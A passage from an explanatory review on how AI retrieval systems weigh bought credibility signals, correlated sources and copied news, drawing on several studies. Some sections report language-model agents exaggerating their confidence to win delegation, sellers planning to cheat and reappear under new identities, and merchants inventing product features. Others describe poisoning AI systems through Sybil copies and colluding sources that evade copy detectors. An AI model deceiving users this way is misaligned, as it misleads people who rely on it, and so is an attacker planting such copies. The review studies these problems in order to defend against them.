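| 5 | 55 | 60 |

At a reward of 5, the seller overtakes the hospital. If the hospital were as good at gaming as the seller, it would have 100 links to the seller's 60, and the difference between them would be the same as before anyone bought links. Gaming therefore destroys information when sites inflate their link counts by different amounts, and honest sites often don't inflate theirs at all.

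Frankel and Kartik also show that a measure can become less informative to its existing users when more people see it, because a larger audience raises the reward for gaming it. They discuss web search as one application. By the same argument, AI assistants that adopt the signals search engines use could make those signals less informative for the search engines.

One response is to expect gaming and set a higher threshold. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) model a designer who publishes a rule and people who then pay to change how they look under it. Suppose each extra link costs a site $1 and passing the test is worth $40. To admit sites with at least 50 natural links, the designer should require about 90, because a site will buy up to 40 links to pass. But this calculation assumes that passing is worth the same to everyone. If it is worth $1,000 to the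 supplement seller, the seller will pay $80 to go from 10 links to 90.

A source can sound confident without paying anything. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study a two-round game in which an AI agent states how confident it is about a task and earns a fee whenever the user delegates the task to it, even if it fails. They prove that always reporting honestly is not an equilibrium. If users believed the agent was honest, they would attribute any failure to bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation.

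They then gave a language model the agent's role and told it the true probability of success for each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculated that this behaviour removes 68% of what users could have gained by delegating. A user who understood exactly how the agent exaggerates could recover less than a third of that loss. The rest can't be recovered because the agent makes the same report in good cases and bad ones, so the user cannot tell them apart. The same limit applies to any signal that honest and dishonest sources both buy.

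### Penalties in markets run by language models

Two studies from 2026 tested penalties on language models that act as merchants. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, by Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, copies of GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. A seller made $4 on a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. When ratings were the only safeguard against cheating, all the sellers revealed plans to cheat near the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them. About 63% planned to come back under a new identity. The researchers had probed the sellers for such plans, and the probing itself may have suggested some of them.

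In a second version of the market, sellers could back a claim with an $8 deposit. A buyer who received the wrong quality could pay $1 to challenge the seller and take the deposit, which turned the cheat's profit of $6 into a loss of $2. Buyers don't have to challenge every lie for this to work. If q is the chance of a challenge, lying is less profitable than selling a good product when:

6 − 8q < 4

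This holds when buyers challenge more than one lie in four. Misrepresented sales fell from about 46 per run to 14, while total sales rose from 357 to 462. Sellers and buyers were both better off on average.

The effect was less clear when the sellers could message one another and the researchers simulated a price war. Sellers misrepresented about 8 sales with deposits and 10 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. Each condition had only five runs, all with one model. The deposit also depends on someone being able to establish the truth after the sale, which is easy in a simulation but hard when the claim is about a rare drug interaction.

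*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. Its merchants were four language models that wrote product listings. The platform received no information about which claims were true, only complaints, some of them filed by mistake by satisfied customers. Telling the merchants to be honest was not enough. Under competitive pressure, they invented 63% to 80% of the features they added.

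The obvious remedy, lowering a seller's reputation in proportion to complaints, has two faults. It punishes honest sellers for mistaken complaints, and it is too lenient on trusted sellers, because buyers examine their claims less closely and complain less often when misled. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that corrects for both:

penalty = c × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)

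The constant c sets the overall severity, and reputation runs from 0 to 1. There is no penalty if the complaint rate is below 7.5%, so an honest seller with a 5% rate of mistaken complaints loses nothing. Above that level, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for the same complaints as one with no reputation. This is nearly the opposite of the beta reputation system, in which a long good record reduces the effect of new complaints.

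In the simulations, honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 96% under the beta system and 91% under a strong flat penalty. This penalty also had the best combined score on all four models, counting both misled buyers and honest sellers' lost sales. But the figure of 3.6 comes from an assumption about how quickly scrutiny declines with reputation, and a platform can't work out that rate from complaints alone.

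The penalty protected buyers mainly by steering them away from low-rated merchants. By itself it hardly changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest only when a short note, sent after each fall in their score, reminded them to watch their reputation and sales. With the note and a memory of past penalties, the rate of fabrication fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. So anyone applying signalling theory to AI merchants can't simply assume that they will respond to incentives as profit-seeking people would. A platform can send such a note to merchants it runs itself, but a dishonest owner can make its agent ignore it.

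Applying either scheme to web pages would be harder. People who read an AI answer seldom know which page misled them, and many never learn they were misled, so there may be no complaints to count. A company that can pay for praise can probably also buy complaints about a rival, and Yang and colleagues leave colluding merchants to future work.

### What a lie is worth

To judge a purchasable signal, we need to compare two amounts. One is the cost of faking it:

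cost of faking = price + chance of being caught × loss the source can't escape

The other is the value of being believed on the claim in question. For a commercial claim, this is roughly:

value of being believed = readers reached × share who buy as a result × profit per sale

A credibility signal is good evidence of honesty if honest sources can afford it but faking it costs more than a liar would gain from being believed. Suppose 10,000 people read in AI answers that a supplement is safe to take with blood thinners, 2% of them buy it, and the seller makes a $30 profit on each sale. Being believed is then worth $6,000 to the seller. If the seller can buy a respected old domain for $3,000, the domain's age and links should add little to our trust in the claim. A claim that the capsules contain no gelatine might matter to only 100 of those readers. At the same rates it is worth $60, so a seller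 who bought the $3,000 domain just to lie about gelatine would lose money.

A domain can therefore be strong evidence for one claim and almost worthless for another, which is a reason to weight sources claim by claim, even when the credibility signal belongs to the whole site. A retrieval system has no access to a seller's accounts, but it can check whether a page sells the product it recommends. The price of advertising beside a search also gives a rough idea of how much the people searching are worth to sellers. Neither clue helps much with political claims, where the payer may want votes or influence instead of sales.

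A seller can also reuse a signal it has bought. After buying the domain to lie about blood thinners, the seller can use it to lie about gelatine at no extra cost. For signals like domain age, a model should therefore compare the cost of faking the signal with everything the owner might gain from lying on the site, including from future lies. A deposit on a single claim is harder to exploit this way, because the seller has to put up new money for each lie.

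## When do agreeing sources count as more than one?

In the supplement example, seven of nine pages say the pill is safe with blood thinners. If seven pharmacists reached that answer separately, their agreement is strong evidence. If seven writers paraphrased one press release, the seven pages together are about as good evidence as the press release alone. If the seller paid for all seven, they are not evidence at all. The pages might read the same in all three cases, but the value of their agreement depends on how they were produced and on which pages the search engine left out.

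### Independent witnesses

Agreement between independent sources quickly raises the probability of a claim. Each supporting source that is right 70% of the time multiplies the claim's odds by 7/3. If the odds start even, one such source gives a probability of 0.70, two give 0.845 and three give 0.93.

Reports on opposite sides cancel. For independent and equally reliable sources, the odds depend only on the margin, as List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, explains:

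factor on the odds = (r / (1 − r)) ^ (number of yes reports − number of no reports)

Seven sources against two therefore count the same as five against none, or 52 against 47. At r = 0.7, each of these splits multiplies the odds by about 69. A system that tells users "78% of sources agree" is reporting a proportion, which doesn't matter under these assumptions.

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 how group size affects the accuracy of majority votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that if voters are independent and each has the same probability above one half of being right, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, about 75% in a group of 11 and about 98% in a group of 101. Taken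 literally, the theorem implies that a retrieval system could reach any accuracy short of certainty by fetching enough pages that are each only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

Counting agreeing sources separately is risky because their errors may not be independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistake because of shared evidence, shared concepts or even a noisy room.

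### When everyone has the same evidence

Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the hair, so adding jurors only adds guilty votes. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) builds this possibility into Condorcet's model by letting the truth influence the votes only through the evidence.

In this model, jurors' votes are independent given the evidence, but not given only whether the defendant is guilty. If we knew a defendant was guilty and saw ten jurors vote to acquit, we would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too.

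Dietrich and List prove that as a jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to reach the best reading of the evidence, but the probability that it is right about the defendant approaches only the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. Suppose the evidence misleads one time in ten, and each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time. One guilty vote then multiplies the odds of guilt by 2.8, and five unanimous votes multiply them by 8.9. However many jurors vote guilty, the factor stays below 9. Five unanimous votes from independent jurors with the same individual accuracy would multiply the odds by almost 190.

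Multiplying even odds by 9 gives a probability of 90%, so a court that requires 95% could never convict on the votes alone, even if ten million jurors agreed unanimously. By the same argument, a hundred articles about one clinical trial can establish what the trial found, but they can't make up for a trial that was too short to detect bleeding.

Condorcet's theorem requires independent votes. Treating the shared evidence as given makes the votes independent again, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters may then no longer be right more often than wrong. Suppose pages are right 90% of the time on nine questions out of ten, but only 20% of the time on the tenth, because a misleading press release is in circulation. Averaged over all questions, a page is right 83% of the time. The majority of a very large number of pages is almost always right on the first nine questions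 and almost always wrong on the tenth. Adding pages therefore raises the majority's accuracy from 83% to about 90%, but about 80% of the pages still give a wrong answer to the tenth question.

Sources that each bring new evidence are an exception. If several doctors each run their own test on a patient, the total evidence grows with the number of doctors. On the web, a hundred customers who each weighed the same parcel are closer to this case than a hundred people commenting on one trial.

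### Why the reports alone can't settle it

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) begins with three analysts who predict that a firm will default. One read its audited accounts, another saw its bank payments, and the third interviewed its suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction with different arguments, but all three got it from one credit-rating report. A program that counts votes gives both groups the same weight.

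Bara calls a report an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds no information about the truth once we have the other reports. The name extends Douceur's Sybil identities from people to evidence. Nobody has to intend deception, since an honest summary of a page we have already read also qualifies.

A short proof shows why a program can't always recognise such reports. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and two sources, each right 70% of the time, both assert it. If the second copied the first, the right probability is 0.700. If they are independent, it is:

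0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.845

A program given only the two reports has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer. That answer will be off by at least 0.072 in one case, which is half the gap between the two correct answers. Better estimates of each source's reliability don't help, because the proof already gives the program the correct figure, 70% for both. The program needs information about where the reports came from.

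Adding agreeing sources doesn't remove the problem. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) study AI agents that judge items through a shared representation, as models with similar training might. They prove that, however many agents there are, no statistic of their outputs can distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one.

### How many sources is a related group worth?

Sources can fall between the extremes of copying and independence. Bara derives an exact effective number of sources for a simple case of this kind, in which the reports are numerical estimates of something such as a firm's revenue.

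All m reports descend from one evidence root. The root misses the truth by a random error with variance σ², where variance is the average squared error. Each reader then adds a separate error with variance ν². Averaging the reports shrinks the reading errors and leaves the root's error as it was:

error variance of the average = σ² + ν²/m

If k reports came from k separate roots, averaging would shrink both kinds of error, and the variance would be (σ² + ν²)/k. The effective number of sources is the k that makes the two variances equal. Let ρ be σ²/(σ² + ν²), the root's share of each report's error variance. This is also the correlation between the errors of any two reports. (Earlier, ρ stood for the probability that a source is reliable.) Solving for k gives:

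effective number of sources = m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

As m grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | 2 reports | 10 reports | 100 reports | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even with a correlation of only 0.1 between them, a hundred reports give less information than ten independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied a related model in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low".

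Wu uses the same formula for claims that are true or false, dividing the combined log-odds of a related group by 1 + ρ(m − 1). If seven pages are each right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.5, they count as 1.75 sources and multiply the odds by about 11. If they were counted as independent, they would multiply the odds by 16,384. Bara shows that the discount is exact for bell-shaped errors of equal size and equal correlation. In other cases it is an approximation, and can be a poor one for coordinated sources.

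The formula also needs a value for ρ, and estimating it requires questions with known answers, which are scarce on the open web.

### Reading one memo 32 times

Bara tested the theory in more than 20,000 calls to a small language model, which read memos about the revenue of invented companies. Each memo gave one business segment's revenue directly and the other two indirectly, for example as a percentage of the first. The model had to work out the company's total revenue. The figures in the memos deviated at random from the true revenue.

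One program combined the model's estimates as if they were independent and produced a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one estimate per company, the interval contained the true figure for 94.0% of 300 companies. With 32 estimates per company, all from the same memo, it contained the true figure for 26.3%. The interval kept narrowing as the program added estimates, although the error in the memo stayed the same.

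A control experiment held the number of estimates at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. With one memo, the intervals were right for 40.0% of companies. With 16 memos, one per estimate, they were right for 92.7%, the same as for a program that knew which estimates shared a memo. The overconfidence therefore came from the shared memo, not the number of estimates.

The intervals from the program that knew about the shared memo still fell to 85.0% accuracy in the tests with a single memo, because the program assumed that each reading's errors were independent. In fact, the model tended to repeat its mistakes, and its reading errors had a correlation of 0.719. Bara estimated that 32 readings of a memo were worth about 1.2 independent reports, compared with about 2.8 if the reading errors had been independent. Allowing for the repeated mistakes restored accuracy to between 94.0% and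 95.3%. Bara chose to test this correction after seeing the simpler one fail, but estimated the correlation from separate companies.

This matters for retrieval systems that use several copies of one model to summarise a source and then treat their agreement as confirmation. All these results come from one model and one kind of arithmetic task, so the figures themselves won't carry over.

A further experiment tested whether a program could infer shared origins from wording. For each of 200 companies, four estimates came from either one memo or four. Without changing the estimates, Bara attached stock explanations to them in either similar or different words. The program then grouped explanations that looked alike and counted each group as one source. Changing the wording changed the average number of groups by 1.425, compared with 0.040 for going from one memo to four.

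The program wrongly merged 62.2% of similarly worded pairs from different memos and wrongly separated 84.6% of differently worded pairs from the same memo. No similarity threshold could bring both error rates below 84.6%.

This test was very hard because the stock explanations contained nothing from the memos, so no program could have used them to work out the number of memos. The result shows that a thorough rewrite can defeat a comparison of wording, but not how often ordinary rewriting does. Similar wording is still a useful clue when people copy carelessly, and other methods, such as comparing publication times, can help identify a common origin.

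### When one party may control every source

Knowing which documents each report draws on isn't enough to show that the reports are independent either. Bara notes that a source may lie about where its material came from, and that reports based on different documents can still share a hidden cause. For example, a supplement seller can commission seven original articles, each citing a different study, on condition that they all reach the same conclusion.

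Suppose that with probability c one party controls all n sources and makes them assert the claim whether or not it is true. Otherwise the sources are independent, and each is right with probability r. If the claim is true, unanimous support can arise through coordination, with probability c, or because n independent sources were all right, with probability (1 − c)rⁿ. If the claim is false, it can arise through coordination or because they were all wrong. Dividing the two totals gives:

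likelihood ratio = [c + (1 − c)rⁿ] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − r)ⁿ]

The table assumes that each source is right 80% of the time and that there is a 5% chance the sources are coordinated. The last column shows the probability of coordination after we see the sources agree, for a claim that started at even odds.

| Agreeing sources | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with c = 0.05 | Chance of coordination afterwards |
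|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 10% |
| 2 | 16 | 7.5 | 13% |
| 3 | 64 | 9.3 | 17% |
| 4 | 256 | 8.5 | 20% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 7.2 | 24% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 3.0 | 50% |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 1.2 | 90% |

Unanimous agreement is strongest as evidence with three sources and almost worthless with twenty. If honest sources err one time in five, twenty of them have only a 1.2% chance of all supporting a true claim, so coordination becomes the better explanation.

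The decline is much smaller when honest sources are rarely wrong. If each is right 99% of the time, three agreeing sources multiply the odds by 19.4 and twenty multiply them by 16.5. But no number of sources, however reliable, can raise the ratio above 1/c, which is 20 here. A single interested source that was reliable with probability 0.95 would have the same limit, so a group we suspect is under common control is worth no more than one such source.

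The chance of coordination, c, should depend on how much someone could gain by lying about the claim. It should also fall as n rises if the payer has to pay for each source. Suppose c halves with each extra source, starting from 5% for one source. Five agreeing sources then multiply the odds by about 96, and ten by about 1,100. In this example, further agreement keeps strengthening the evidence in the long run if each extra source reduces c by more than a fifth, because the chance that honest sources all agree falls by a fifth with each one added. Where a vendor will place 13 posts for $14, c will hardly fall as n rises. Twenty posts on such platforms are therefore much weaker evidence than twenty reports from outlets that are expensive to corrupt.

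### Unanimity that is too good to be true

The same reversal can happen when nobody is cheating. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated it for police line-ups. Using figures from earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, for instance because only the suspect fits the description, and that 90% of witnesses in these line-ups choose the suspect regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks below 95% with three unanimous witnesses, then falls as more agree. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

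*The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) describes another case in which more support can lower a rational reader's confidence. In its model, a question that attracts more interest produces more successful experiments, so another weak success can suggest that many people have looked into the question. That makes a lack of strong results more suspicious.

Gunn and colleagues also defend an ancient Jewish rule that required a court of 23 judges to acquit a defendant if all of them voted to condemn. Under the coordination formula, too, unanimous agreement can be weaker evidence than agreement with one dissenter. If a controlling party always makes every source agree, a single dissenter proves that the sources are independent. Four sources for a claim and one against would then multiply its odds by 64, compared with 7.2 for five in favour.

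A retrieval system can reasonably treat suspicious unanimity among web pages as a reason for caution, but it shouldn't treat a little disagreement as proof that the pages are independent. A payer who knew about such a rule could commission one mildly critical article to make four favorable ones more convincing. Police line-ups don't have this problem, because biased procedures don't adapt to the statistics used to detect them.

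### The pages the search left out

These calculations assume that we have seen every source. A search engine usually shows only some of them, and it may select pages that agree. If the query is "supplements that are safe with blood thinners", pages that call a supplement safe match it best.

Suppose ten independent sources have covered whether a supplement is safe, each is right 80% of the time, and the search engine shows three pages that say "safe" whenever at least three exist. From those pages we learn only that at least three of the ten sources say "safe". This is almost certain if the supplement is safe, but it also happens 32% of the time if the supplement is dangerous. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3.1, instead of the 64 it would be if we had picked three sources at random and all three said "safe".

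| Sources that exist | Likelihood ratio of three selected pages |
|---|---|
| 3 | 64 |
| 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.3 |

On a popular subject, a search can find three pages that support almost any answer, so their agreement means little. If the search also leaves out pages that disagree, honest sources will look unanimous too, so twenty agreeing pages are no longer a sign that somebody arranged the agreement.

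Examining the selected pages more closely won't reveal what the selection left out. In an example by Chang and Zhang, three AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who accept 120. The experts' judgments don't show how many good papers the reviewers rejected, so the 120 could be anywhere from 13% to all of the good papers.

The overlap between the reviewers' finds helps estimate how many good papers they all missed. Among the good papers that the third reviewer missed, the first two both found six, and each found another 30 that the other did not. If good papers found by one reviewer are at least as likely as the rest to be found by another, all three must have missed at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150. A retrieval system could compare the results of two separate searches in a similar way, although both may favour the same answer.

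Chang and Zhang's most dependable remedy is to check a random sample of what the filter rejected. In their example, experts would need to read 192 of the 800 rejected papers to estimate missed papers as a share of the collection, to within five percentage points. A retrieval system can't draw a random sample of the whole web, but it can read some lower-ranked results and search for the opposite claim. If a search for the supplement's dangers also returns three confident pages, the agreement among the original three should count for little.

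### When related sources are worth more than one

Counting every group of related reports as a single source would throw away real evidence, because people who read the same document don't always make the same mistakes. If a trial's statistics are hard to interpret, ten pharmacists who study them separately can correct one another. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, their ten reports are worth 2.7 independent ones. A reporter may also start from a press release and then call a hospital, which gives the story a second original source.

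Coordinated sources can be informative too. When a drug regulator discovers a dangerous interaction, dozens of health departments may publish the same warning on the same day. Suppose the regulator would arrange such a warning whenever the danger is real, but only 5% of the time when it isn't. As the number of agreeing departments grows, the likelihood ratio now approaches 1/0.05, or 20, instead of falling to 1, so the departments together provide about as much evidence as the regulator alone. Gunn and colleagues describe a similar recovery for faulty tests that keep a little of their accuracy. As unanimous results accumulate, confidence first falls and then rises back towards certainty.

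Philosophers disagree about whether varied evidence always supports a claim more than the same amount of evidence from one source. Bovens and Hartmann's model of unreliable sources allows exceptions. Suppose each source has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source asserts the claim at random 10% of the time. If two sources each assert the claim once, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of 12. If one source asserts it in two separate reports, they rise by a factor of 26. An unreliable source would assert the claim twice only 1% of the time, so the repetition is good evidence that the source is reliable.

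The result depends on the assumption that an unreliable source chooses its answer afresh each time. If the source has a fixed bias, as Claveau proposed, it multiplies the odds by 3.5 however often it repeats a claim, while two independent sources still multiply them by 12. Sellers and the writers they pay have such a bias. For their claims, a second source is stronger evidence than a repeat from the first, unless the same company paid them both.

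## Do language models mistake copies for confirmation?

A model that counts seven paraphrases of one press release as seven sources will be overconfident. Experiments from 2026 show that many models make this mistake, including some that can identify which reports share a source. The strongest models can weigh related reports almost perfectly, but so far only when researchers explain in the prompt how the reports are related.

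### How much news is copied

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies. Their program splits the start of each article into overlapping runs of five words and compares two articles by:

overlap = runs that appear in both / runs that appear in either

Two articles from different outlets count as near-copies if their overlap is at least 0.6. By this test, 18.9% of the articles in the sample had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and many articles' copies fell outside it.

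The researchers labelled 150 of the linked pairs. In 52 pairs both outlets carried the same news agency story, in 40 they had the same owner, in 22 they had licensed the same material, and in 8 they had reproduced a press release. One pair came from a site that republishes other outlets' articles. The other 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login notices. Ignoring lines that recur in many articles removed most of these errors and left the overall share at 18.9%. Most of this copying is ordinary business, but anyone who counts each outlet as a separate source will count one agency story many times.

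### Three reprints instead of one

To see whether models make that mistake, Metales and colleagues asked four of them to judge 80 false claims about invented people, such as where somebody was born. The prompt attributed each claim to one or more invented newspapers. Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table shows how often they accepted them with reports:

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
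|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical, from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten identical, from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three identical, from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

Accepting a claim was not in itself a mistake here, because the models knew nothing about these people. They accepted true claims about them at nearly the same rates. Some of the rise in acceptance from one report to three is also defensible, because each report was a single short sentence and two reporters could easily write the same one. The last row shows a clearer failure, since Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted the claims about as often with the note that all three reports were reprints of one wire story.

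Three copies of a report from one outlet did not make Llama 3.2 more likely to accept its claim than a single report did, but attributing the same copies to three outlets raised acceptance to 71%. Anyone who can create Sybil identities could exploit this by publishing the same report under several names.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell too far when a note said the reports were copies. Three copies of one report deserve the same trust as a single report, which this model accepted 64% of the time. With the note, it accepted none of the claims, including the true ones. When the researchers labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, its acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. A system that wrongly labels honest reports as copies could therefore make such a model reject true news. A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any of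 the four models.

Repetition also sways models when the documents are longer. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models documents that contradicted their initial answers to disputed yes-or-no questions. Rewordings of a single document changed 70% to 77% of the answers, depending on the model, compared with 63% to 68% for documents from different sources. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, so its style may explain part of the difference. Repetition had less effect when the prompt already contained a document on each side. In that case, the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, responded more to different documents than to rewordings.

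Copies seem to have little effect when the retrieved documents all support the same answer. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on questions about fictional events, using only documents that supported the right answer. Extra copies and rewordings did not significantly change accuracy, while adding documents of different kinds, such as a news story and a blog post, raised it by 17% to 47%. A retrieval system could therefore probably replace copies with different documents without losing accuracy on simple factual questions.

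The way a system divides material into records also affects how much influence that material has. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) kept the content fixed and changed only the grouping. Presenting related material as separate records increased its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points, and wrongly merging separate material reduced it by 9 to 32.

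### Recognising rewritten copies

If a model ignores notes about copying, a system can remove the copies before the model sees them. The program that compares runs of five words is good at finding lightly edited copies. It linked 92% of reprints to their originals after Metales and colleagues removed the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text. But when they had phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrite 200 articles, the program linked none of the rewrites to their originals.

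A rewrite usually keeps the names, figures and quotations of the original, whereas a reporter who covers the same event separately tends to find new ones. The researchers turned this into a second test:

novelty = items in the later article that the earlier one lacks / items in the later article

An item is a named person, place or organisation, a date, a number or a quotation. The program treats the later article as a copy if its novelty, the share of its items that are new, is below 0.4. For example, a rewritten press release with two new items out of ten has a novelty of 0.2. An article by a journalist who also interviewed a pharmacist and a regulator might have seven new items out of ten, for a novelty of 0.7.

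| Later article | Share the test treats as copies |
|---|---|
| Rewritten by phi4 | 91% |
| Rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Rewritten by Llama 3.2 | 81% |
| Rewritten by phi4, with invented details added | 74% |
| Real article that shares a source with the earlier one | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 1% |

The test works much better on machine rewrites than on ordinary journalism. Journalists who start from a wire story or a press release usually add new names and figures, so the test missed 83% of such articles. Some of those additions may be real evidence, in which case the article deserves more weight than a copy but less than an independent report.

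More worryingly, the test compares only the items in each article, not what the article says about them. An article reporting that a minister confirmed a story may contain the same names and dates as one reporting that the minister denied it, so the program could discard the denial as a copy.

### Showing the judge one report per chain

Metales and colleagues built these detectors to protect continual learners, which are models that keep training on new claims. A second model, the judge, decides which claims the learner trains on. The judge sees either every report of a claim or only the earliest report from each chain of articles that the detectors have linked as copies.

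In a simulated stream, where the text comparison caught copies at its measured rate, showing one report per chain reduced the copied lies that judges accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. It cost at most 4.2 points of accepted truths. The researchers then inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both detectors on them. These are the shares of claims that the two smaller judges accepted:

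| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies in rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lies from two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The result for reprints overstates how well the program works, because the researchers had used the same program to find the reprints. The results for rewrites don't have this problem. The protection also made Llama 3.2 much less likely to accept true claims, since copies had been persuading it of those as well as false ones.

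The colluding sources agreed on a lie without copying each other, so the detectors had nothing to remove. A supplement seller who commissions separate articles from several bloggers would get past the detectors in the same way.

Counting chains without a judge is a poor substitute. In the simulation, a rule that accepted any claim with two chains let in 57% of the copied lies. Each lie had ten copies, and the chance that the detector missed at least one was:

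1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

Under this rule, a single undetected copy counts as a second source, so an attacker benefits from sending more copies. The rule also rejected half of the true claims because only one chain had reported them.

Training on a lie once did most of the damage, and repetition added little. The learner absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people when it trained on every copy and 83% when it trained on each claim once.

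### When counting each source once makes answers worse

Designers sometimes tell a model to count each source once, even though related reports that aren't exact copies can each add information. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measured how this instruction affects the answers.

The experiment used 2,976 puzzles in which two sources each give three yes-or-no reports, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The puzzles differ in how strongly the errors in one source's reports are correlated. A dependence of 0 means the reports err independently, and 1 means they are all right or all wrong together. The prompt states these figures, so each puzzle has an exact answer.

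Suppose a puzzle starts at even odds and all six reports say yes. One report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Counting each source once therefore gives odds of 1.86², or about 3.4 to 1, whatever the dependence. The correct answer changes:

| Dependence | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reports that a source's three yeses are worth | 3 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Correct probability of yes | 98% | 89% | 83% | 78% |
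| Probability if each source counts once | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% |

The second row shows the effective number of sources, calculated exactly for yes-or-no reports. Following the instruction gives the right answer when the sources are fully dependent, but discards most of the evidence when they are independent.

Shao and colleagues scored each answer by its squared distance from the correct probability:

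error = (model's probability − correct probability)²

In the example, a model that obeys the instruction at zero dependence has an error of (0.78 − 0.98)², or 0.04. These are the results for all 744 puzzles with zero dependence:

| Model | Answers that matched the rule | Average error without the instruction | Average error with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 | 0.000 | 0.044 |
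| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 | 0.079 | 0.065 |

Opus and Sol had almost no room to improve, because their answers were already almost exactly right. They followed the instruction perfectly, which made their answers as wrong as the rule's. Luna had made too little use of the reports and stayed close to the starting probability, and the instruction moved it somewhat closer to the correct answers. But it hardly ever gave the rule's answer. In 164 of the 165 cases where it did, that answer was the same as the starting probability, so Luna could have matched it by ignoring the reports.

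The instruction's effect on Haiku depends on the evidence. Haiku gives too much weight to agreeing reports from one source, which does the most harm when those reports are copies. The instruction cut Haiku's error from 0.031 to 0.001 at full dependence but hurt performance at zero dependence, even though Haiku followed the rule about as often in both cases. A developer who tested only whether Haiku followed the rule would miss this difference.

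A gentler prompt avoided most of the harm. It told the models that copies add nothing, but that different reports from one source may add something, depending on how the source produced them. Across the four models and four levels of dependence, this prompt never raised the average error by more than 0.0002. But it also helped less where the models needed correcting, reducing Haiku's error at full dependence by only 0.003.

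The instruction was to use each source's earliest report. Using the majority of each source's three reports instead would still give every source one vote, but at zero dependence it would lower the expected error of a model that followed the instruction from 0.045 to 0.019.

### Several papers from one trial

Medical research has many related reports that aren't copies. A clinical trial may produce a main paper and later papers on subgroups or side effects. Each can add detail, but they all describe the same patients. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep track of this overlap.

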